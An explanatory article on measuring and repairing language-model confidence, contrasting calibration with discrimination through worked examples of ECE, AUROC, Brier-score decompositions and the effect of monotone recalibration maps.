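# Calibration versus discrimination in post-hoc repair of language model confidence

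## Confidence in language models and what preference tuning does to it

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. Anyone who relies on its answers therefore needs a *confidence score*, a number that should be higher when an answer is more likely to be correct. With a good score, a clinic could send doubtful answers to a doctor, and a program could stop before acting on a bad guess. A score is *calibrated* when it matches how often the answers are correct, so that 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are correct. The training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant often makes the scores less calibrated. Engineers can restore calibration afterwards with little computation, but determining how much these methods repair takes both experiments and mathematics.

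### Three scores for one answer

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, $x$, it computes a number called a *logit*, $L(y;x)$, for every token $y$ in its vocabulary $V$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp L(y;x)}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp L(z;x)}$$

The software picks a token (under "greedy" decoding, always the most probable one), appends it to the text and repeats the step.

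Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" with the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. Suppose the logits for the three letters are 1, 4 and 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The exponentials are 2.7, 54.6 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the *token probability* of (B) is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually take the largest probability at the position of the answer letter, called the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP). Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, computed the MSP for 14 chat models.

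Free-text answers are harder to score because they run over several tokens. A common score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, three tokens at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 have a product of 0.68 and a geometric mean of 0.88. This mean reflects wording as well as fact. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured one model that answered in whole sentences, and words such as "official" lowered the mean although they had no bearing on whether the answer was true. Another method is to sample several answers, group them by meaning and use the share of the largest group. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this with ten samples per question in *Just Ask for Calibration*, because many commercial models did not expose their token probabilities.

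*Stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is a confidence that the model writes in words or digits when prompted to do so. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) contains three recent prompt wordings, which request a decimal between 0 and 1, a digit from 0 to 9, and a choice of low, medium or high. Tian and colleagues also offered models a list of phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. With the decimal prompt, the output for the president question might be "B" and then "0.99". The 0.99 is generated text and need not match the 0.94 from the softmax.

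The third score is *P(True)*. The prompt repeats the question, adds a proposed answer (George Washington) and asks whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability of the token for "True". It is calculated in the same way as token probability, but the model now judges one answer instead of choosing among several. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved it, and on short answers it improved further when the prompt also included several of the model's own attempts at the question.

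These scores can disagree about the same answer, and one can be calibrated while another is not, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" means little unless it specifies which score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users of a chat product see only the text, which can include stated confidence but not token probability.

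### Where the probabilities come from

In *pretraining*, developers train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why this should produce calibrated models almost as a by-product. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, moving a little probability away from its top answers would lower the loss, and if that adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest. Their experiments fit it. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

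*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training on a smaller set of good responses, so that the model answers a question rather than just continuing the text. The loss has the same form as in pretraining.

*Preference tuning* trains the model on judgements of which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model $r$, to predict their choices. They then adjust the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

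$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term penalizes drift away from the model as it stood before this stage, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ its loss is

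$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The gradient pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Neither formula has a term for how often an answer is true. Both favour piling probability on whatever the judges like best, and this is the usual first explanation for overconfidence in tuned models.

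*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) differs from preference tuning because its reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance whether a sum is right, instead of from human preferences. Some models go through both kinds of training, so comparing the base model with the finished model cannot separate their effects.

Huang and colleagues could separate the effects of the training stages in the Tülu 3 family, whose developers released a version of the model after every stage. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions and counted the confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a mean token probability of at least 0.95. The base model made 63, the SFT model 258, the DPO model 621 and the final RLVR model 852. Confident correct answers also became more common, but more slowly, so the share of errors among confident answers rose from about 4% to about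 13%. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 38 confident errors for the same base model. Still, DPO accounts for a bit less than half of the rise in this family, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of a chat model's overconfidence to preference tuning.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Calibrated scores fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

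Take twenty answers that fall into three bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.5 | 5 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 5 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The first bin lies above the diagonal and the other two below it. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the picture into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*,

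$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Here that gives $0.25 \times 0.15 + 0.25 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.20$. The absolute value matters. Average confidence over all twenty answers is 0.775 and accuracy is 0.65, a difference of only 0.125, because the underconfident bin cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE does not allow that cancellation between bins.

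*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, which is close to perfect calibration. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

ECE values from different papers are often not comparable. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Tian and colleagues defined the measure with squared gaps. The reliability diagram does not show how many answers each point represents.

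### The GPT-4 diagrams

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Both use the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. In the left diagram, the pretrained model's points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, and its ECE is 0.007. The right diagram shows the model after post-training, labeled "ppo" for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Its ECE is 0.074.

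Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The base model and the RLHF model scored equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tested, although the diagrams were based on different questions.

The figure of 0.074 may look mild partly because the diagrams include the probability of every option, A to D, and not only the option the model chose. A hypothetical model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 85% of the time has an ECE of 0.15 on its chosen answers. When all four options are counted, a quarter of the entries have probability 1 and a gap of 0.15. The other three quarters have probability 0 and a gap of 0.05, because 5% of them are the correct option. The ECE is then 0.075, half the earlier value. So 0.074 should not be compared with figures that use only the chosen answer, which is what most later work reports.

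Few developers have followed OpenAI's example of publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Evidence on newer models therefore comes mostly from outside researchers, who can see token probabilities only where a developer exposes them.

### Repair after the fact

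The year before the GPT-4 report, Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model was very poorly calibrated, and they largely fixed this on three evaluations by changing a single number. This was a *post-hoc* correction, which processes only the model's scores and leaves its weights fixed. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also describes its method as leaving the parameters unmodified.

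The usual procedure is to collect answers, label each as correct or incorrect, and fit a *recalibration map*, a function that replaces each score by a new one. It needs labelled questions that resemble those the model will meet in use. Three standard methods recur throughout the literature:

- Temperature scaling divides all the logits $z$ by one positive number $T$ before the softmax: $\hat{q} = \max_k \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k$.
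- Platt scaling passes a single score $z$ through a logistic curve with two fitted parameters: $\hat{q} = \sigma(az + b)$.
- Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function $f$ that comes closest to the correctness labels $y_i$ (1 or 0) in squared error: $\min_f \sum_i (f(\hat{p}_i) - y_i)^2$.

Kadavath and colleagues changed the temperature to 2.5. In the president question, this turns logits of 1, 4 and 0 into 0.4, 1.6 and 0, and the probability of (B) falls from 0.94 to 0.67, though (B) is still the chosen answer. That probability is far too low for an easy question about George Washington, but temperature scaling lowers confidence on every question, easy or hard, so that confidence matches accuracy on average. Guo and colleagues used this one parameter to reduce an image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

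A low ECE is also easy to obtain with confidence scores that are useless for finding errors. If each of the twenty answers in the table is given a confidence of 0.65, they all fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, and the ECE is zero. But with identical scores, there is no way to tell which seven answers are wrong. Plaut and colleagues describe the opposite case, a model whose MSP is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Those scores are badly calibrated, yet a cut-off at 0.85 would catch every error. A repaired diagram therefore shows that the scores are calibrated, but not whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

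## Calibration and discrimination defined and measured

Calibration and discrimination both describe how a confidence score varies with correctness over a set of questions. For a question drawn at random from the set, $S$ is the confidence score for the model's answer, and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The definitions do not depend on where $S$ comes from, so they apply to token probability, stated confidence and P(True).

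### Definitions

In the notation of *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026), $C = P(Y = 1 \mid S)$ is the accuracy among answers that share the same score $S$. A score is perfectly calibrated when $C = S$ with probability one. This is stricter than requiring average confidence to match average accuracy, because the averages can match when overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the average of $|S - C|$ by grouping answers with similar scores into bins.

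For discrimination, draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and call their scores $S^+$ and $S^-$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S^+ = S^-)$$

A value of 1 means that every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that incorrect answers tend to score higher than correct ones. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a cut-off against the share of incorrect answers that do, as the cut-off falls. The area under it equals the probability in the formula.

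AUROC uses only comparisons between scores, so it suits signals whose numbers are on the wrong scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) favors it over ECE and the Brier score because stated confidence is often mis-scaled and the share of sampled answers that agree can take only a few values.

Neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other, as the two extreme cases from the previous section show for a model that gets six of ten questions right. The score from Plaut and colleagues, 0.9 on correct answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, has an AUROC of 1 but an ECE of $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.38$. A constant score of 0.6 has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same constant to separate knowing the average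 error rate from knowing which answers are wrong. A calibrated score's AUROC cannot fall below 0.5, however, because higher scores go with higher accuracy.

### A ten-answer example

Most real scores lie between these extremes. Suppose the same model, again with six of ten answers right, produces only two confidence values:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
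| 0.90 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |

The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.19 and 0.50, so ECE is $0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.345$. Ten equal-width bins would put all the answers in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.945 and accuracy is 0.60. ECE would again be 0.345, but only because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups.

A wide bin can hide large calibration errors when the errors vary within it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found a gap of only about 2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in an image classifier's top bin. Yet the classifier was right only half the time on images with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91. Those images had little effect on the bin's average because most images in the bin had confidence above 0.98.

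For AUROC, pair each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs:

- In 12 pairs the correct answer has 0.99 and the wrong one 0.90.
- In 10 pairs the two scores are equal, four times at 0.99 and six times at 0.90.
- In 2 pairs the correct answer has 0.90 and the wrong one 0.99.

Ties count half, so AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 = 17/24$, or about 0.71. The score is therefore useful even though it is poorly calibrated. Keeping only the five answers at 0.99 raises accuracy from 60% to 80%.

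### Splitting the Brier score

The *Brier score* is the mean of $(S - Y)^2$, so lower is better. In the group at 0.99, each correct answer contributes 0.0001 and the wrong one 0.9801. In the group at 0.90, each correct answer contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. The ten contributions sum to 3.4305, which gives a Brier score of 0.343.

This number mixes the two properties, but a little algebra separates them. In a group with common score $s$ and accuracy $c$, the mean squared error is

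$$c(1-s)^2 + (1-c)s^2 = (s-c)^2 + c(1-c)$$

Averaging over the groups gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S-Y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(S-C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[C(1-C)\big]}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

In the example, the calibration term is $0.5 \times 0.19^2 + 0.5 \times 0.50^2 = 0.143$. The refinement loss is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.20$. Replacing the confidence of 0.99 with 0.8 and that of 0.90 with 0.4 would reduce the calibration term to zero and leave the refinement loss at 0.20.

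*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that refinement loss is the lowest loss that any function of the score can reach. The paper therefore estimates refinement loss by fitting a recalibration map and measuring the loss that remains. The choice of map matters because real scores rarely repeat exactly. If every answer has a different score, a map that assigns each score its observed accuracy outputs only 0 or 1, and the refinement loss appears to be zero. Binning the scores or fitting a simple curve avoids this error.

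Whether 0.20 is good depends on what one could achieve without any confidence signal. A constant score of 0.6 is calibrated and has a Brier score of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The difference, 0.04, is the *resolution* of the score, which is the improvement that comes from telling some answers apart. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, derives the whole split from three Brier scores: those of the raw score (0.343), the recalibrated score (0.20) and the constant (0.24). Raw minus recalibrated is the calibration term, and constant minus recalibrated is the resolution. So

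$$0.343 = 0.143 - 0.04 + 0.24$$

where the last term, the *uncertainty*, depends only on the model's accuracy.

The table compares the four scores discussed so far, all for a model with six of ten answers right:

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 if correct, 0.8 if wrong | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
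| 0.99 and 0.90 (the example) | 0.345 | 0.71 | 0.343 | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| 0.80 and 0.40 (after recalibration) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |

The uninformative constant has a better Brier score than both uncalibrated confidence scores, including the one that sorts the answers perfectly. Anyone who compares raw Brier scores therefore risks discarding a good confidence score that only needs recalibrating.

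Financial forecasts show the same conflict in real data. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared two models that forecast the daily variance of a US stock-index future from 2008 to 2022. They used a different loss but split it into the same three terms. The model with the lower loss (1.775 against 2.522) had the larger miscalibration term (0.034 against 0.000). A standard calibration test rejected it, so a regulator who tested only calibration would have passed the worse forecaster. The rejected model had the lower loss because its discrimination term was much larger (6.732 against 5.951).

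Refinement loss and AUROC both concern discrimination, but refinement loss depends only on which answers share a score and how accurate each group is, while AUROC also depends on how the scores are ordered. If the first row of the table is reversed, so that correct answers score 0.8 and wrong ones 0.9, AUROC drops from 1 to 0 because every pair is now in the wrong order. The refinement loss stays at 0 because the score still separates right answers from wrong ones, and a map that swaps the two values would restore the correct order.

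### From weather forecasts to any proper loss

These ideas come from weather forecasting, where the Brier score dates from 1950. Frederick Sanders published the two-term split in 1963, and Allan Murphy published the version with resolution and uncertainty in 1973. In the early 1980s, the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg defined refinement as a property separate from calibration. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) retells their example of two forecasters in a place where it rains on half the days. One always announces a 50% chance of rain, while the other announces either 100% or 0% and is always right. Both are calibrated, but the first is useless. DeGroot and Fienberg called the first the least refined forecaster and the second the most refined.

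They also showed that the split holds for yes-or-no events under any strictly proper loss, not only squared error. A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probability. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the result to outcomes with several categories, such as rain, hail, snow or sunshine. Another common proper loss is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For the ten answers it is 1.18, of which 0.59 is calibration and 0.59 refinement. The constant score of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.67, which is again lower than the raw score's but higher than the recalibrated score's.

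The terms vary by field. Meteorologists also use "reliability" for calibration and "sharpness" for resolution. Yona and colleagues note that cognitive scientists use "resolution" for much the same thing as discrimination.

### Grouping loss

Refinement loss itself has two sources. Some answers may be uncertain in a way that no available information could settle. Others may look alike only because the score lumps them together. To separate the two, let $X$ stand for everything known about the question and the answer, and let $Q = P(Y=1 \mid X)$ be the chance of correctness given all of it. For any proper loss $\ell$, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado write

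$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(S,Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S,C)]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C,Q)]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(Q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}$$

Here $e(q)$ is the expected loss of a forecaster who reports the true probability $q$, and $d(p,q)$ is the extra loss from reporting $p$ instead. For the Brier score, $d(p,q) = (p-q)^2$ and $e(q) = q(1-q)$.

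Their example has two equally large groups of cases. In one the chance of success is 0.9, in the other 0.1, and the score is 0.5 throughout. Half of all cases succeed, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Yet the grouping loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-0.9)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-0.1)^2 = 0.16$$

The irreducible part is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, which added to the 0.16 gives the Brier score of 0.25. If the groups were geography questions and chess puzzles, a score equal to the accuracy on each topic would remove the entire 0.16. A reliability diagram of the constant score does not show this, because it has only one point, which lies on the diagonal.

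The scores and correctness labels in the ten-answer example don't determine how its refinement loss divides. Two of the five answers at 0.90 are correct. Each of the five may have had a 40% chance of being right, in which case nothing in $X$ could improve on a score of 0.4. Or the two correct answers may have been on a topic where the model never fails and the other three on a topic where it always does, in which case a better signal could separate them completely. Telling these cases apart takes further information about the answers, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a strong reference model as a stand-in for $Q$.

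How much of the loss is irreducible also depends on what $X$ includes. If $X$ is only the topic of a question, a lot of uncertainty remains. If $X$ is the full text of a factual question and its answer, it determines whether the answer is right. In principle, all the refinement loss is then grouping loss, although recovering it would require knowing every fact in question. Irreducible loss is therefore relative to the available information, and a model with access to a search engine may have less of it than one without.

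### The accuracy-coverage curve

People often use confidence scores to decide which answers to withhold. For a cut-off $\tau$, *coverage* is the share of answers with $S \geq \tau$, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the *accuracy-coverage curve* as the set of coverage and accuracy pairs for all cut-offs. Some papers plot the error rate instead of accuracy and call the result a risk-coverage curve.

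The curve for the ten-answer example has only two points, 80% accuracy at 50% coverage and 60% at full coverage. Keeping seven answers, for example, would require choosing two of the five tied at 0.90 by some other means. If ties are broken at random, the area under the curve is 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a constant score.

The best possible curve for a model with accuracy $a$ stays at 100% until coverage reaches $a$, when the correct answers run out, and then falls as $a/c$ at coverage $c$. Its area is $a(1 - \ln a)$, or 0.906 for $a = 0.6$. A model that is right 91% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence has a flat curve with an area of 0.91. A confidence score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones can therefore have a larger area than one that separates them perfectly, if its model is more accurate.

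Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) want a measure to reward accuracy, since a system can prevent undetected errors either by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. They object that a handful of errors at the very top of the ranking can dominate the area, because each one lowers accuracy at every coverage level, most of all at the low ones. They found a case on real images where the method with both lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better area.

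Their alternative averages, over all coverage levels, the share of *all* answers that are both kept and wrong. Lower values are better, and the formula shows what each property contributes:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The ranking affects only the first term, since the second depends only on accuracy. For the ten answers, the terms are 0.07 and 0.08, so perfect ranking would reduce the total from 0.15 to 0.08. The constant score on a model with 91% accuracy gets 0.045, which is better than even that 0.08. Such measures are useful for choosing between whole systems, but they are not enough on their own to tell whether tuning damaged the confidence score.

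AUROC measures only the ranking, so it does not directly give the number of answers a model must withhold to reach a target error rate. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among the remaining answers to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the figure fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. They report that published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact percentages are specific to their simulated scores, because two sets of scores with the same AUROC can have errors at different places in the ranking.

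### When AUROC values are comparable

AUROC is straightforward to compare between two confidence scores on the same answers, because the same answers are correct for both. When models differ in accuracy, AUROC can move in a misleading direction. In the ten-answer example, suppose the two correct answers at 0.90 become wrong and nothing else changes. Accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, and the top half is still 80% correct, so the model has only got worse. But AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.92, because the correct answers that were hardest to tell from errors are now errors.

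Ding and colleagues took a real image classifier's 10,000 predictions and relabelled the 300 least confident correct ones as wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, while AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%. They concluded that AUROC compares models fairly only when they make the same predictions, and recommended risk-coverage curves for other comparisons. The two approaches largely agree when models are equally accurate. Ding and colleagues proved that, in this case, one model's ROC curve is nowhere below another's exactly when its risk-coverage curve is nowhere worse. If the curves cross, the areas under them can still rank the models differently.

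*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) disputes the conclusion, arguing that real models do not lose accuracy in this artificial way because a model that makes different predictions will also have different confidence scores. Across 523 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC ranked fourth in accuracy. This is good evidence that AUROC does not systematically favour weak models, but it does not make any particular pair of models comparable, since each model's AUROC still depends on its own set of errors.

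The choice of questions also affects AUROC. Adding ten very easy questions to the example, all answered correctly with confidence 0.999, raises AUROC from 0.71 to 0.89 without changing the order of the original ten answers. An AUROC of 0.89 on one benchmark and 0.71 on another may therefore reflect only a different mix of easy and hard questions.

Pooling several answers per question raises a related problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, describe two questions with ten answers each. Nine answers to the first are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. AUROC over the twenty answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, so the score is no help in picking the right answer to either. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general relation:

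$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that come from the same question. In the two-question example it is 0.18.

The difference is large in practice. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873 with an estimate of problem difficulty that ignored the solution text. A reconstruction of a published method that predicts success from a solution's first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 but only 0.496 within problems. Zhou and colleagues tested four scores based on token probabilities, using five recent open models. All four scores were better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

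Most benchmarks collect one answer per question, which makes $\lambda$ zero, so their AUROC values measure ranking between questions only. This ranking is relevant for a clinic that sends doubtful answers to a doctor, because recognizing hard questions is useful there. A program that samples ten answers to the same question and must pick the best needs to rank answers within a question, which these AUROC values don't measure.

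Even with one answer per question, pooling different kinds of question can make AUROC misleading. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) describes a benchmark whose four parts range in accuracy from about 0.4 to over 0.8. A method can get a high pooled AUROC there only because its scores are higher on the easier parts, and pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods. Plaut and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each dataset, though their reason was to keep large datasets from outweighing small ones. A fair comparison of a model before and after preference tuning needs the same questions and should report accuracy alongside AUROC, because tuning can change which answers are wrong as well as how the model scores them.

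## Why a monotone map cannot improve the ranking

Recalibration changes the confidence scores but not the questions or answers, so it is fair to compare AUROC before and after. A strictly increasing recalibration map leaves both AUROC and the accuracy-coverage curve unchanged. Maps that merge scores or reverse their order can raise or lower AUROC, but they cannot add information that the score lacks.

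### The invariance proof

Let $g$ be a strictly increasing map, and take any two answers with scores $s$ and $s'$. If $s > s'$, then $g(s) > g(s')$, and if $s = s'$, then $g(s) = g(s')$. The map therefore preserves the order of every pair, including ties. AUROC depends only on comparisons between the scores of correct and incorrect answers, so it cannot change.

The accuracy-coverage curve depends on which sets of answers a cut-off can keep. Suppose a cut-off $t$ on the new scores keeps at least one answer, and let $s_{\min}$ be the lowest old score among the answers kept. Any answer with an old score of at least $s_{\min}$ has a new score of at least $g(s_{\min}) \geq t$, so it is also kept, and by definition no answer with a lower old score is kept. A cut-off at $s_{\min}$ on the old scores therefore keeps the same answers. Conversely, a cut-off at an answer's old score $s$ keeps the same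 answers as a cut-off at $g(s)$ on the new scores. The same sets of answers can therefore be kept using either score, with the same coverage and accuracy.

In the ten-answer example, mapping 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.90 to 0.4 reduces ECE from 0.345 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.343 to 0.20. AUROC stays at 0.71 because the mapping doesn't change which answer has the higher confidence, or whether the two tie, in any of the 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

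The cut-off does have to change. A program that accepts answers at 0.95 or more keeps five answers before the map is applied and none after. To keep the same five, it needs a cut-off above 0.4 and no higher than 0.8. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar et al., 2026) likewise describes strictly increasing maps as changing the scores and their cut-offs but not the order of the answers.

Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever its fitted slope is positive, so it preserves the ranking. (Temperature scaling works on the logits, not on the score, and can reorder some answers when there are more than two options.) *Pinocchio* (2026) reports that Platt scaling, fitted on 100 samples for each model, reduced the ECE of a separately trained calibrator that scores language models' answers and, as expected, left its AUROC unchanged. AUROC was lower on subject areas missing from the calibrator's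 training data, and recalibration in those areas restored calibration but not the lost discrimination.

### Ties and isotonic regression

A monotone map need not be strictly increasing. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a step function, which gives the same new score to every answer on the same step. The cut-off argument then holds in only one direction. Any set of answers kept by a cut-off on the new score could also be kept by a cut-off on the old score, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove, but some of the old sets are no longer available because no cut-off can separate tied answers. They therefore conclude that the ROC curve is unchanged only up to the treatment of ties.

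Other statements of the result omit this condition. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a framework for diagnosing classifiers, includes a proposition that every non-decreasing map leaves AUROC unchanged. The proof shows that a higher score remains *at least* as high after the map, then concludes that the map preserves the ranking of every pair. But a constant map is non-decreasing, and it lowers the AUROC of the ten answers from 0.71 to 0.5.

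Whether a merger helps or hurts depends on the accuracy of the groups it joins. Suppose a map merges two neighbouring score groups. The upper group has $P_1$ correct and $N_1$ incorrect answers, the lower group has $P_2$ and $N_2$, and the whole set has $P$ and $N$. Before the merger, the correct answer is on top in $P_1N_2$ of the pairs that span the two groups and at the bottom in $P_2N_1$. Afterwards all these pairs are ties and count half, so

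$$\Delta\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{P_2N_1 - P_1N_2}{2PN}$$

The change is positive exactly when the lower group is more accurate. For the ten answers it is $(2 \times 1 - 4 \times 3)/48 = -5/24$, which is the drop from 0.71 to 0.5.

The smallest example in which merging scores helps has two answers, a wrong one scored 0.9 and a correct one scored 0.8, so AUROC is 0. A non-decreasing map cannot place the correct answer above the wrong one, but it can tie them. Isotonic regression gives both a score of 0.5, which raises AUROC to 0.5.

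The usual algorithm for isotonic regression, called pool adjacent violators, repeats this step throughout the data. It sorts the answers by score and assigns each its own label, 0 or 1, as a starting value. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it continues until the values never fall. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, point out that the algorithm averages only where the labels contradict the order of the scores. Averaging in those places raises AUROC on the data used for fitting.

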